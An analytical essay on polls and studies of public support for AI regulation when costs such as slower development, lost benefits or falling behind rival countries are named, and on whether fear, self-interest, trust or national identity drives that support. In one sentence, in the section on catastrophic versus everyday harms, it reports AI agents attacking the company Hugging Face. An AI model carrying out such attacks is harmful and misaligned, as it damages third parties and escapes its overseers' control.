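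Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and so had no obvious reason to hope for this result. But 80 percent probably overstates support for costly rules on frontier AI. "Maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and that the other side wants to remove them, and people tend to dislike losing a protection they think they have. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so someone who worries only about stolen bank details would choose the rules too. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep.

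When YouGov asked a similar question about putting regulations in place in seven European countries, support ranged from 55 to 73 percent. Americans seem unlikely to be keener on regulation than people in all seven countries, so Gallup's wording probably accounts for part of the difference.

In the Gallup survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules when the question mentioned no cost, compared with the 80 percent who chose rules over speed. The 17-point gap gives a rough idea of how much mentioning slower development matters. Only 3 percent did not agree that AI should be subject to rules, so at least 6 of the 9 percent who chose speed must also think it needs some.

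However, only 54 percent thought the US government should create rules for private AI companies, about the same as the 53 percent who wanted companies to work out a shared set. So at least 26 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep its rules even if that slowed development, but did not say it should write rules for AI companies. These people might not vote for a new national law.

Many people would presumably welcome slower AI progress, so they wouldn't see it as a cost of regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow.

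Some of the others would accept slower development too. Even if everyone in that 64 percent chose the rules in Gallup's question, nearly half of the remaining 36 percent would also have to choose them to reach 80 percent. Republicans are a better test, because only about half of them think AI is developing too fast, while 79 percent would keep the rules. Roughly three in ten Republicans therefore seem willing to accept slower development than they would like. These figures come from separate polls, so the estimates are rough.

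Other American polls cover competing goals but don't make respondents choose between them. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. Most also wanted the government to grow the economy.

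*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most voters in a Fox News poll put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The question sets one goal against another, but few people would want to say they oppose the public interest.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. The survey presented slowness as part of the policy, not as a drawback, so the result can't show how many people would accept slower progress for the sake of safety.

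### Missing out on benefits

In September 2026 the news organisation POLITICO and the polling company Public First asked about a larger sacrifice, a pause in AI development. They surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States from 13 to 15 September, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because it could bring significant benefits.

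Support for a pause ranged from 45.1 percent in Germany to 50.8 percent in the United Kingdom, according to *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki. Between 30.6 and 39.8 percent chose to continue, depending on the country.

Some reports of this poll overstate the result. The Romanian outlet Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* claims that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but then gives the range as 45 to 51 percent. Support in Germany was clearly below half. Even Britain's 50.8 percent may not be a majority, since the margin of error is 2.2 points and the true figure could be from about 48.6 to 53 percent.

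To Pontiki more accurately calls the result a plurality, meaning that more people chose the pause than chose to continue. That much looks solid everywhere. Suppose the country where the pause was least popular was also the one where continuing was most popular. The pause would still lead there by

45.1 − 39.8 = 5.3 points.

With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on a gap between two answers to the same question is about 4 points, so even a lead this small is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Depending on the country, 9 to 24 percent of respondents chose neither side, and they could decide a referendum.

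The answer options also combine a pause with the view that AI is already good enough. People who fear future AI but find today's disappointing therefore have no option that clearly fits, and people who are content with their current chatbot may choose the pause without caring much about risk.

In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until developers could prove that AI was safe, compared with at most 51 percent in any country in the POLITICO poll. Naming the benefits probably explains some of this gap, but the promise of proven safety may also have made the earlier proposal more attractive.

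Irtafax reports that 55 to 65 percent of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Even the lowest of these figures is higher than support for a pause in any country, so some people in every country saw such a risk and still did not choose a pause. They may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, doubted that a pause would work, or been unable to decide.

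Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told POLITICO that this was a typical technology panic. He pointed out that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain had rarely or never used AI, and argued that most people had heard frightening stories about AI without experiencing its benefits. He expects that to change as more people use AI.

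The figure he cites doesn't show that most people lack experience, because it is consistent with up to two-thirds using AI more often. But he may be right that support will fall. People who never use AI lose little when its development stops, and might feel differently if they relied on it at work. Gallup found that 46 percent of AI users trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31 percent of all adults. Spain is slight evidence against him. Spaniards were the exception in the POLITICO poll, and they were also the most in favour of regulation in YouGov's European survey, even if it slowed development.

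The poll's timing may have raised support for the pause, because Public First was interviewing people just as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. More preferred to slow it down, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

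### Falling behind other countries

POLITICO and Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind others in AI for the sake of safety. To Pontiki reports that 53 percent would in Canada and the United Kingdom, and that in several of the six countries more people accepted falling behind than rejected it. In the United States, nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the country should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

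The result depends on what people thought they would get in return. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report, says the Canadians and Britons would accept a lag if safety could be guaranteed. To Pontiki says they would accept a possible loss of technological advantage to put safety first. Guaranteeing safety would offer people much more than prioritizing it, and no government could honestly promise a guarantee. To Pontiki's version is more detailed and balanced, so it's probably closer to the question people answered.

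In the United Kingdom, about as many people accepted a lag behind other countries (53 percent) as wanted a pause (51 percent). Falling behind therefore doesn't seem to put Britons off more than missing AI's benefits does. But the lag question was only about a more careful approach, which is easier to accept than a complete stop.

Canada and the United Kingdom already trail the United States and China in AI development, so many respondents there may have thought they were accepting a slightly larger gap rather than losing a lead. People who expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, as respondents in the POLITICO poll tended to, might see some advantage in letting other countries go first.

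Trump voters were less opposed to caution when the question didn't mention other countries. They split 44 to 40 in favour of a pause, which is close enough to be a tie given the wider margin of error for a subgroup. When the question did mention other countries, nearly half refused to let the US fall behind. The two questions differ in other ways, but the answers suggest that these voters find competition a more persuasive argument against caution than lost benefits.

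Many Americans want both rules for AI and a national lead in it. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent would keep the rules even if development slowed. At least 59 percent of adults must therefore hold both views (80 + 79 − 100). Vigers and Lall take this to mean that Americans still prefer rules despite their ambitions for the country. That is true if the rules only slow development, but Gallup never asked whether people would keep them if the United States lost its lead.

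Americans' uncertainty about the race makes the overlap easier to understand. In the same survey, 32 percent were unsure how the United States compared with other countries, while 34 percent thought it was keeping pace, 22 percent falling behind, and 12 percent moving ahead. Someone who doesn't know where the country stands can easily assume it has time to spare for safety rules.

### Jobs, growth and other economic losses

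Two older academic studies tested economic arguments more directly. Ehret ran a conjoint experiment in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Participants judged AI systems that differed in their economic consequences and in their ethical ("normative") features, such as whether they discriminate or invade privacy.

Both kinds of feature strongly affected people's answers. People's views on restricting AI therefore depend on more than principle, and a rule would probably lose some support if the government showed that it would destroy jobs or hold back growth. Ehret also wanted to know whether the two kinds of concern interact. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of people would ban a discriminatory system with no economic benefit, but only 40 percent would if it created many jobs. If creating jobs reduced support for banning a fair system by just 5 points, economic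 benefits would matter most where people had the greatest moral objections.

People in different countries differed considerably in how they weighed moral objections against economic concerns when deciding whether to prohibit AI. Lundgren and Tallberg later found similar differences in how strongly people prioritized safety over innovation, in a survey that included four of Ehret's five countries.

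The economic consequences in this experiment come from the AI system, not the regulation. The results are therefore more informative about a ban, which would prevent the system's benefits, than about testing or licensing, which would delay them or make them more expensive.

In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, arguments about the costs of regulating it, and arguments that someone other than the government could regulate it. The arguments covered data privacy, misinformation, security, the replacement of workers and discrimination.

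All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in many of these areas and most of the countries. In most areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support the most. This is the clearest evidence from several countries that support for AI regulation depends partly on people not thinking about its costs.

People can be as worried about AI as before and still decide that a particular rule isn't worth the money, so Gallego and Kuo go too far when they conclude that drawing attention to costs can reduce concern about AI. Lower support also doesn't necessarily mean losing a majority. A 10-point fall from 55 percent would end majority support for regulation, but the same fall from 80 percent would leave it very popular.

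Their study might overstate the effect of costs on support for frontier regulation today. Most of the areas they covered involve everyday harms, and people may tolerate higher costs to prevent a catastrophe. They also did their fieldwork two years before AI company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. On the other hand, companies fighting a real bill would repeat their arguments for months, with figures and sympathetic examples, whereas a poll question usually mentions the cost in half a sentence. The large majorities in these polls would probably shrink during such a campaign, unless the bill's supporters campaigned just as hard on the risks.

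### Can the alternatives make a fair case?

The AI Policy Institute says most of the policy questions in its June 2026 survey "paired each option against its strongest objection". If so, its large majorities would be good evidence that people still support regulation after hearing a serious argument about its costs. Besides the choices between standards, bans and no regulation, the Institute offered these pairs.

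| More regulation | Alternative | Chose more regulation | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated data centres | Unregulated data centres | 73% | 6% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | A light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government | Standards led by companies | 62% | 24% |

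The question that asks people to choose between safety review and AI opportunity comes closest to naming a cost, because "opportunity" reminds them that there is something to lose. On that question, 69 percent chose the cautious side, compared with the 78 percent who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Mentioning the benefits of AI may have reduced support, but other differences in wording could also explain the gap.

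The no-regulation option doesn't seem to include the strongest objections to regulation. In its introduction, the AI Policy Institute fairly sets out the sceptics' case that AI is speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to medical and legal expertise and helping small businesses grow, and that early rules would sacrifice these gains and give ground to China. But its description of the no-regulation option includes none of these points, while the standards option names the dangers it would prevent. Voters choosing between the two would see the benefits of regulation but few of its drawbacks.

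Other wordings favour regulation more subtly. Comparing AI review with drug approval reminds people of a system that most of them know and probably trust, but not of the years that new medicines can spend in it. The regulated data centres came with job protections such as worker retraining, which may be why some people chose them. The proposed ban on more powerful AI would last only until research proved such systems safe, which makes it easier to support than a permanent ban.

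The Institute's interest in finding large majorities doesn't make the results wrong, and it published its full question wording so that others could check it. Even national-security testing, the least popular form of oversight in the survey, won by 59 percent to 23. Biased wording would be unlikely to produce a lead that large if most voters opposed regulation.

The sample is less precise than its size suggests. The Institute recruited 1,007 likely voters through online panels and weighted their answers, and its margin of error of 4.2 points is what a simple random sample of about 540 people would give. This hardly matters for a 62 to 24 result, but it does for results from smaller groups, such as voters under 35. These voters, who will live with the costs of regulation longest, supported required review by 50 percent, compared with 65 percent of all voters.

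### Taxes and prices

The trade-off questions from Gallup, POLITICO and the AI Policy Institute don't mention a sum of money. People who accept slower progress may not accept a tax, because they may expect AI companies to bear the loss from a delay but would pay a tax themselves. Pollsters often name a monthly amount when they ask about climate policy, and this would also work for questions about a safety regulator or a levy on AI subscriptions.

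Lopsided majorities should survive a charge better than narrow ones. In Gallup's question, about 90 percent of the people who took a side chose the rules. In the POLITICO poll, the share choosing a pause could have been as low as 53 percent of those who took a side (45.1 against 39.8). Suppose people are as sensitive to price as in the invented example of mandatory testing, where each dollar a month takes 0.04 off a package's score. The charge at which support falls to half is then

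ln(80 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 55 dollars a month for Gallup's rules, and

ln(45.1 ÷ 39.8) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 3 dollars a month for the pause.

These calculations show why it matters whether regulation starts with the support of nine in ten people or just over half. They are not estimates of what people would pay, because the price sensitivity is made up. Real survey answers would also need a discount for hypothetical bias.

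The table shows the main results by the cost named in each question. The question wording is paraphrased, and the percentages are out of a total that includes undecided respondents.

| Cost named | Countries | Choice or argument | In favour of caution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | United States | Keep safety and data security rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% (9% against) | Vigers and Lall |
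| Slower development | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain | Effective regulation, or free development | 55–73% (11–20% against) | YouGov |
| Lost opportunity | United States | Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% (19% against) | AI Policy Institute |
| Lost benefits | Canada, France, Germany, Spain, United Kingdom, United States | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 45–51% (31–40% against) | Irtafax |
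| Falling behind other countries | Canada, United Kingdom | Put safety first even if the country may lose a technological advantage | 53% in each | To Pontiki |
| Economic consequences of AI systems | Chile, China, Germany, India, United Kingdom | Restrict or prohibit AI systems with different features | Varied strongly with the economic consequences | Ehret |
| Costs of regulation in general | China, Germany, India, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | Arguments about what regulation costs | Fell in most policy areas | Gallego and Kuo |

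## Do people back regulation out of fear, self-interest or trust?

People who support regulation even if it slows AI development may fear AI's effects on society, want to protect their own jobs, or distrust the companies. The motive matters for frontier regulation. Testing whether new models can help make a pathogen should appeal to someone who fears a pandemic, but it does nothing for a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot.

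If fear drives support, people who think AI is dangerous should favour regulation whatever their job, and their support should fall if they come to see AI as less dangerous. If self-interest drives it, support should be strongest among people in occupations that AI threatens, rise when people learn that their kind of work is at risk, and weaken when new jobs appear.

The effect of trust is harder to predict. Distrust of companies should raise support for regulation, because distrustful people won't want to leave safety to the industry. Trust in government could also raise support, since people who trust officials expect their rules to work. But it could lower support if those people assume officials already have AI under control.

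### Fear and trust in the United States

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared fear and trust using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. The survey ran from May to July 2023, so the results are dated. The researchers registered the survey method in advance but not their hypotheses about trust and risk, which left them more freedom in analysing the answers.

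The survey measured two kinds of support on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for slowing AI averaged 4.8, based on statements for and against regulation that slows development and one about public campaigns to slow it. Support for bans averaged 4.7, covering bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The survey measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

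The table shows standardised effects, with and without perceived risk in the analysis. An effect of 0.49 means that people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk score 0.49 standard deviations higher in support, with the other measures and demographic characteristics held constant. "Ns" means the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Measure | Slowing, without risk | Bans, without risk | Slowing, with risk | Bans, with risk |
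|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (ns) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk has by far the largest effect on support. On the original scale, an extra 1.6 points of perceived risk goes with about 0.8 points more support for slowing AI and nearly 1 point more for bans. Trust in companies makes no clear difference to support for bans once the analysis accounts for perceived risk. People who trust the companies may oppose bans mainly because they see less danger.

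Agreement bias probably inflates the effect of perceived risk, since all four risk statements describe AI as harmful and all three ban statements favour a ban. The effect is smaller, though still large, for the questions about slowing, which include a statement opposed to regulation.

Trust in government looks like a reason to back regulation in this table, but people who trusted the government were not actually keener on it. The correlation between the two was −0.05 for slowing and −0.01 for bans. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50), and people who trust the companies are less keen on slowing AI (−0.41). To compare people who trust the companies equally, one can combine these correlations:

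(−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21.

This is close to the 0.23 in the table. So greater trust in government may not increase support for slowing AI if trust in the companies rises too.

### Why trust mattered less in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who see AI as a risk, but no clear association between support and trust in government or technology firms. Differences in question wording probably explain most of the disagreement about trust in government. Two of the three questions in the AIMS measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and only one asked whether people trust them. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in their government, without mentioning AI.

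When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, its effect fell to 0.08 for both slowing and bans. Even that depends on holding trust in AI technology constant, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not do. With only trust in companies held constant, the published correlations give an effect on support for slowing of

(−0.28 + 0.41 × 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.

Also holding perceived risk constant, as Lundgren and Tallberg did, raises this figure to about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The two surveys therefore hardly conflict. Among Americans with the same level of trust in companies, those who think governments are able to regulate AI are somewhat more likely to want it slowed, but general confidence in government makes little difference.

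The results on trust in companies differ because the researchers asked about different policies. Someone who trusts OpenAI can still agree that "AI requires regulation", especially now that its chief executive says so too, but is less likely to want the government to slow OpenAI down. In the AIMS data, perceived risk correlated with support at 0.60 for slowing AI and 0.64 for bans, compared with 0.11 for Lundgren and Tallberg's milder statement. The difference in policies may explain this gap too, since people with ordinary worries can agree that AI requires regulation, but few would ban a technology they consider safe.

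Trust in government may make people want regulation in countries where the government has a record of restraining companies, but make them less worried about AI in countries where the government promotes the industry. If so, these opposite effects could cancel out in an average of seven countries.

### Fear and strictness in Germany

A German survey also suggests that fear has more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want any. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reanalysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. Ninety percent said there should be legal requirements for AI.

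Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link answers that help to predict one another. Software searches for the arrows that best fit the data, with a penalty for complicated diagrams. In the resulting network, the probability of each answer depends only on the answers with arrows leading into it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any full set of answers. The researchers ruled out implausible arrows, such as one from opinions about AI to age, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows kept appearing.

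In the final network, one arrow leads from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to people's opinion of the European Union's AI rules, and another leads from that opinion to support for legal requirements. No arrow leads directly from the fear to support. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared losing control of AI, 48 percent thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

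But large majorities wanted some legal requirements, whatever they thought of the EU rules. Support was 93 percent among people who found the EU rules not strict enough, 92 percent among those who found them appropriate, and 73 percent among those who found them too strict. Based on how each group views the EU rules, about 91 percent of the most fearful people would support legal requirements, compared with 88 percent of the least fearful.

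The published measures of influence make these links look stronger. According to Cremaschi and colleagues, fear of losing control explains 87.7 percent of the variation in opinions of the EU rules, and those opinions explain 32.9 percent of the variation in support for legal requirements. Their formula divides the variance of the group averages by the total variance. Applied to the percentages they publish for support, it gives only

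0.0040 ÷ 0.0897 ≈ 4.5 percent.

They may have divided by the variation that the network can predict instead of the total variation. That would not change the ranking of influences, with opinions of the EU rules first and voting intention second. Support was 94 percent among left-wing voters and 88 percent among right-wing voters.

Only 23 percent of respondents had heard of the EU rules, so some probably answered from a general feeling about AI. The questionnaire had no direct question about trust in companies or the government, so the German data can't show whether trust matters.

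### One's own job or everyone's

People who worry about jobs may be worried about their own or about everyone's. Political scientists call concern for the whole society or economy "sociotropic". In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) ran an experiment to separate this concern from self-interest. Some participants received news about how technology would affect routine work, others about how it would affect white-collar work that involves thinking, and a placebo group received neither.

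If people care about employment in general, news about either type of work should raise their support for regulation. If they also care about themselves, news about their own type of work should raise it more. On average, the news made only a modest difference. But people who knew more about technology responded strongly and as predicted, so both motives seem to affect them.

Perhaps people who know about technology could better imagine a machine doing the work described. But Heinrich and Witko could not assign this knowledge at random, and people who have it also tend to differ from others in education and occupation. Occupation made no clear difference to support in the seven-country survey.

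Using AI seems to change people's views without making them more worried about their own jobs. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom in July 2023, all with ChatGPT accounts. They asked 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks, including improving an email about a workplace dispute, and the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

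Afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology. But those who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were also more supportive of government retraining, which suggests they were thinking of other people's jobs.

Fear of losing one's job didn't change, so it can't explain why support for limits fell. People's sense of threat fell along with their support, as it would if fear drove support. However, people who have just found a tool useful may support limits less simply because they want to keep it, and may then say it is less dangerous because they like it.

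The experiment also gives some support to the argument that demand for caution will fall as more people use AI. But Haslberger and colleagues measured opinions straight after the tasks, and a few minutes with a helpful chatbot may have little lasting effect. Workers who lose clients to AI over several years will also experience it differently.

Few people in this sample expected to lose their own job. Among those who didn't use ChatGPT, 13 percent of women and 8 percent of men thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology. In a five-country survey in 2025, 57 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and employment. The wording, countries and dates differ, but the gap is so wide that much of the worry is probably about other people's jobs.

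Earlier experiments had mixed results. Haslberger and colleagues describe one by Gallego and colleagues in Spain, in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers. In Zhang's experiments, information about automation changed people's beliefs about it but not the policies they wanted. People who learn that their job is at risk may therefore still not want the government to act.

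### Job losses, profits and new jobs

People are more likely to support rules for AI in the workplace when they expect to get nothing in return for the lost jobs. Social Europe, a political commentary site, published results in September 2026 from a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey was designed to study opinion on several social problems. The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 to 2025 in another, but both dates are before the 2026 public debate about frontier safety.

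Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI that displaces workers, in each of three situations. On average, support for strict regulation was highest when firms cut jobs without making more profit, lower when the job cuts raised profits, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well.

On average, respondents wanted less strict rules when the dismissals were profitable. Anger at companies can't easily explain this, because people who resent firms for getting rich by dismissing workers should want stricter rules in that case. Many respondents apparently thought profits partly compensated the economy, or saw no point in job cuts that benefit nobody. New jobs reduced support for regulation more than profits did, which fits both self-interest and concern for others, because a new job may go to the respondent or to someone else.

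The answers may overstate how sensitive people are to these outcomes. If the same respondents judged all three situations, they could see what differed and may have felt their answers should differ too.

Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, and ideology predicted opinion better than any other personal characteristic in the analysis. The situation mattered at least as much as ideology. When new jobs appeared, every group except the left preferred less than "moderate" regulation on average, and the left nearly did too.

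Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between ideology and support for regulation, although they measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. The difference probably comes from what kind of regulation people were asked about. Left and right have argued about dismissals and profits for generations, but people can't tell from the statement "AI requires regulation" who would gain or lose.

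Support for strict workplace rules was among the highest in the United Kingdom and the United States, and tended to be lower in Denmark, Norway and South Korea. The article suggests that people accept looser rules where unemployment insurance is more generous. This fits Denmark and Norway, but a comparison of eleven countries can't test it because they differ in too many other ways. If it is right, a government could reduce demand for AI regulation by improving unemployment benefits, without making AI any safer.

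### Catastrophe or everyday harms

Campaigners who want rules to prevent catastrophe may get more people to act if they talk about jobs and children. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six topics: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

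Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. There were 18 messages, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), which gives a fairly detailed ranking.

Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, scoring modestly overall but higher among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

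Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so the speed of AI progress, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These are plausible, but the researchers tested only the messages, not these explanations. The ranking could be the same if people simply didn't believe the danger was real, or if they thought an ordinary person could do nothing about extinction.

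The ranking depends partly on the particular messages used. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did badly enough to pull down the average for mental health. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so better-written ones might have improved the result for existential risk too.

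A ranking also can't show whether the lowest message persuades people, because one theme must come last even if all six work. The researchers, who work for organisations involved in campaigning and advocacy, wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They didn't measure support for regulation, and a message that fails to recruit activists can still persuade less engaged people to vote for regulation in a referendum.

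Concern about jobs may not mobilise people either. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. In several polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the same share as were worried about jobs. People may therefore believe in both dangers but consider the one to their livelihoods more urgent.

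Catastrophic risk may also seem less abstract now. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. They ran their test nine months before AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Social Europe notes that such incidents have made loss of control seem less remote. A new test could show whether existential risk still comes last.

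### Would these motives sustain frontier regulation?

Workers' fear of losing their jobs would raise support for some frontier rules much more than others. A pause or a limit on training could delay automation, so workers who fear it have a reason to vote for either. Pre-release testing for bioweapons risks would not protect their jobs, and they might even oppose it if they believed it would eliminate jobs. Politicians could also win these workers over with retraining or a ban on automated dismissals. The frontier rules would then depend on people who worry about catastrophe, who may be too few to pass them.

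Fear fits better, but people can fear AI without expecting a catastrophe. In the AIMS survey, the average rating for "AI is likely to cause human extinction" was 3.9, slightly below the middle of the scale, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. Much of the perceived risk in that analysis could therefore concern surveillance, misinformation or lost jobs. A voter with those worries might prefer privacy laws to an expensive testing regime for a few American and Chinese models.

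It is also unclear how much of the support comes from fear. A person who dislikes AI because it threatens her trade may call it dangerous, and someone who already favours regulation may pay more attention to reports of accidents. In both cases perceived risk and support would be correlated even if fear did not cause support. A campaign that raised perceived risk by one standard deviation would raise support for slowing AI by about 0.8 points out of 7 if fear caused the whole association in the AIMS data, and would have no effect on support if fear caused none of it.

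Experiments can help show whether fear, self-interest or trust leads people to support regulation. In Gallego and Kuo's experiment, arguments about risk changed support for regulation, but the arguments were mostly about everyday harms. A test more relevant to frontier AI would give a random half of respondents evidence about catastrophic risk, then ask everyone to vote on a testing regime with a stated monthly charge.

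## Does attachment to one's own country raise or lower support?

Attachment to one's own country could raise or lower support for costly regulation of frontier AI. A voter who believes frontier AI could cause a catastrophe may accept a costly rule because it protects her compatriots, or reject it because it slows her country's companies while a rival catches up.

Attachment to one's country could raise support for some regulations and lower it for others. A patriotic American might support strict security at AI companies because it keeps models away from Chinese spies, but oppose a pause because it gives Chinese developers time to catch up. National identity and national narcissism could also have opposite effects on support. National narcissists want recognition for their country, which it would get from leading the world in AI but not from quietly preventing an accident.

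No published study seems to have measured national identity and support for AI regulation in the same people. The best evidence that attachment to one's country makes people accept sacrifices comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence that it makes them want their country to race others on AI comes from AI surveys, but these measure party or foreign policy views, not attachment.

### National identity in the pandemic

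Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues surveyed 49,968 people in 67 countries in April and May 2020 for *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic* (2022). They measured national identity by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with two statements. In Brazil, for example, these were that they identify as Brazilian and that being Brazilian is an important reflection of who they are. Three statements measured national narcissism, such as that the nation "deserves special treatment", and five measured support for public health policies, such as closing all schools and universities. People also reported how much they kept their distance from others and how carefully they washed their hands.

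The researchers estimated the links within each country and averaged them, so the results compare people with their own compatriots. Each number in the table shows how much higher people scored on the outcome for each additional point on the trait, with the other two traits held constant. "Ns" marks links that Van Bavel and colleagues don't count as significant.

| Trait | Support for policies | Keeping distance | Hygiene |
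|---|---|---|---|
| National identity | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| National narcissism | 0.029 | −0.007 (ns) | 0.060 |
| Right-wing ideology | −0.050 | −0.028 | −0.016 (ns) |

In almost every country, people who identified more strongly with their nation were more supportive of the policies, but the link was weak. Someone at the top of the identity scale scored about 0.65 points higher on policy support than someone in the middle (5 × 0.129). All three traits together explained only 5 percent of the variation in support within countries.

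In standard deviations, the effect of identity comes to about

0.129 × √3.99 ÷ √3.45 ≈ 0.14,

where 3.99 and 3.45 are the variances of identity and policy support. Perceived risk had an effect of 0.49 on Americans' support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey. So even if the pandemic result carried over to AI in full, national identity would matter less than a third as much as fear.

Agreement bias may account for some of the correlation between national identity and policy support, since both sets of questions asked people whether they agreed with statements. The national narcissism questions did too, but their correlation with policy support was only 0.06, compared with 0.13 for identity. Unless national narcissists actually disliked the policies, agreement bias can explain at most about half of the correlation for identity.

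Van Bavel and colleagues found that national narcissism was linked to slightly higher support for the policies, but this link was less than a quarter the size of the one for identity. They had reason to expect the opposite, because earlier research suggested that national narcissists care more about the nation's image than about their compatriots' welfare, and might prefer to play down an outbreak. The link is also less certain than they report. They give it as significant at the 0.001 level, but a t-ratio of 2.89 across 67 countries gives a p-value of about 0.005. The safest reading is that narcissism made little difference to support.

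National identity and right-wing ideology had opposite effects, even though people who identify strongly with their nation tend to be somewhat more right-wing (a correlation of 0.18). Republicans may feel more attached to their country than Democrats do, but a difference between the parties in American polls on AI can't show the effect of that attachment.

### Did people stay at home?

People can exaggerate their support for rules in a survey, so Van Bavel and colleagues also looked at behaviour in 42 countries. They compared pre-pandemic World Values Survey answers about national pride and closeness to the nation with Google's location data on how much people's movements changed in April and May 2020. Movement fell more in countries where people had felt more attached to the nation (the correlation between attachment and change in movement was −0.40).

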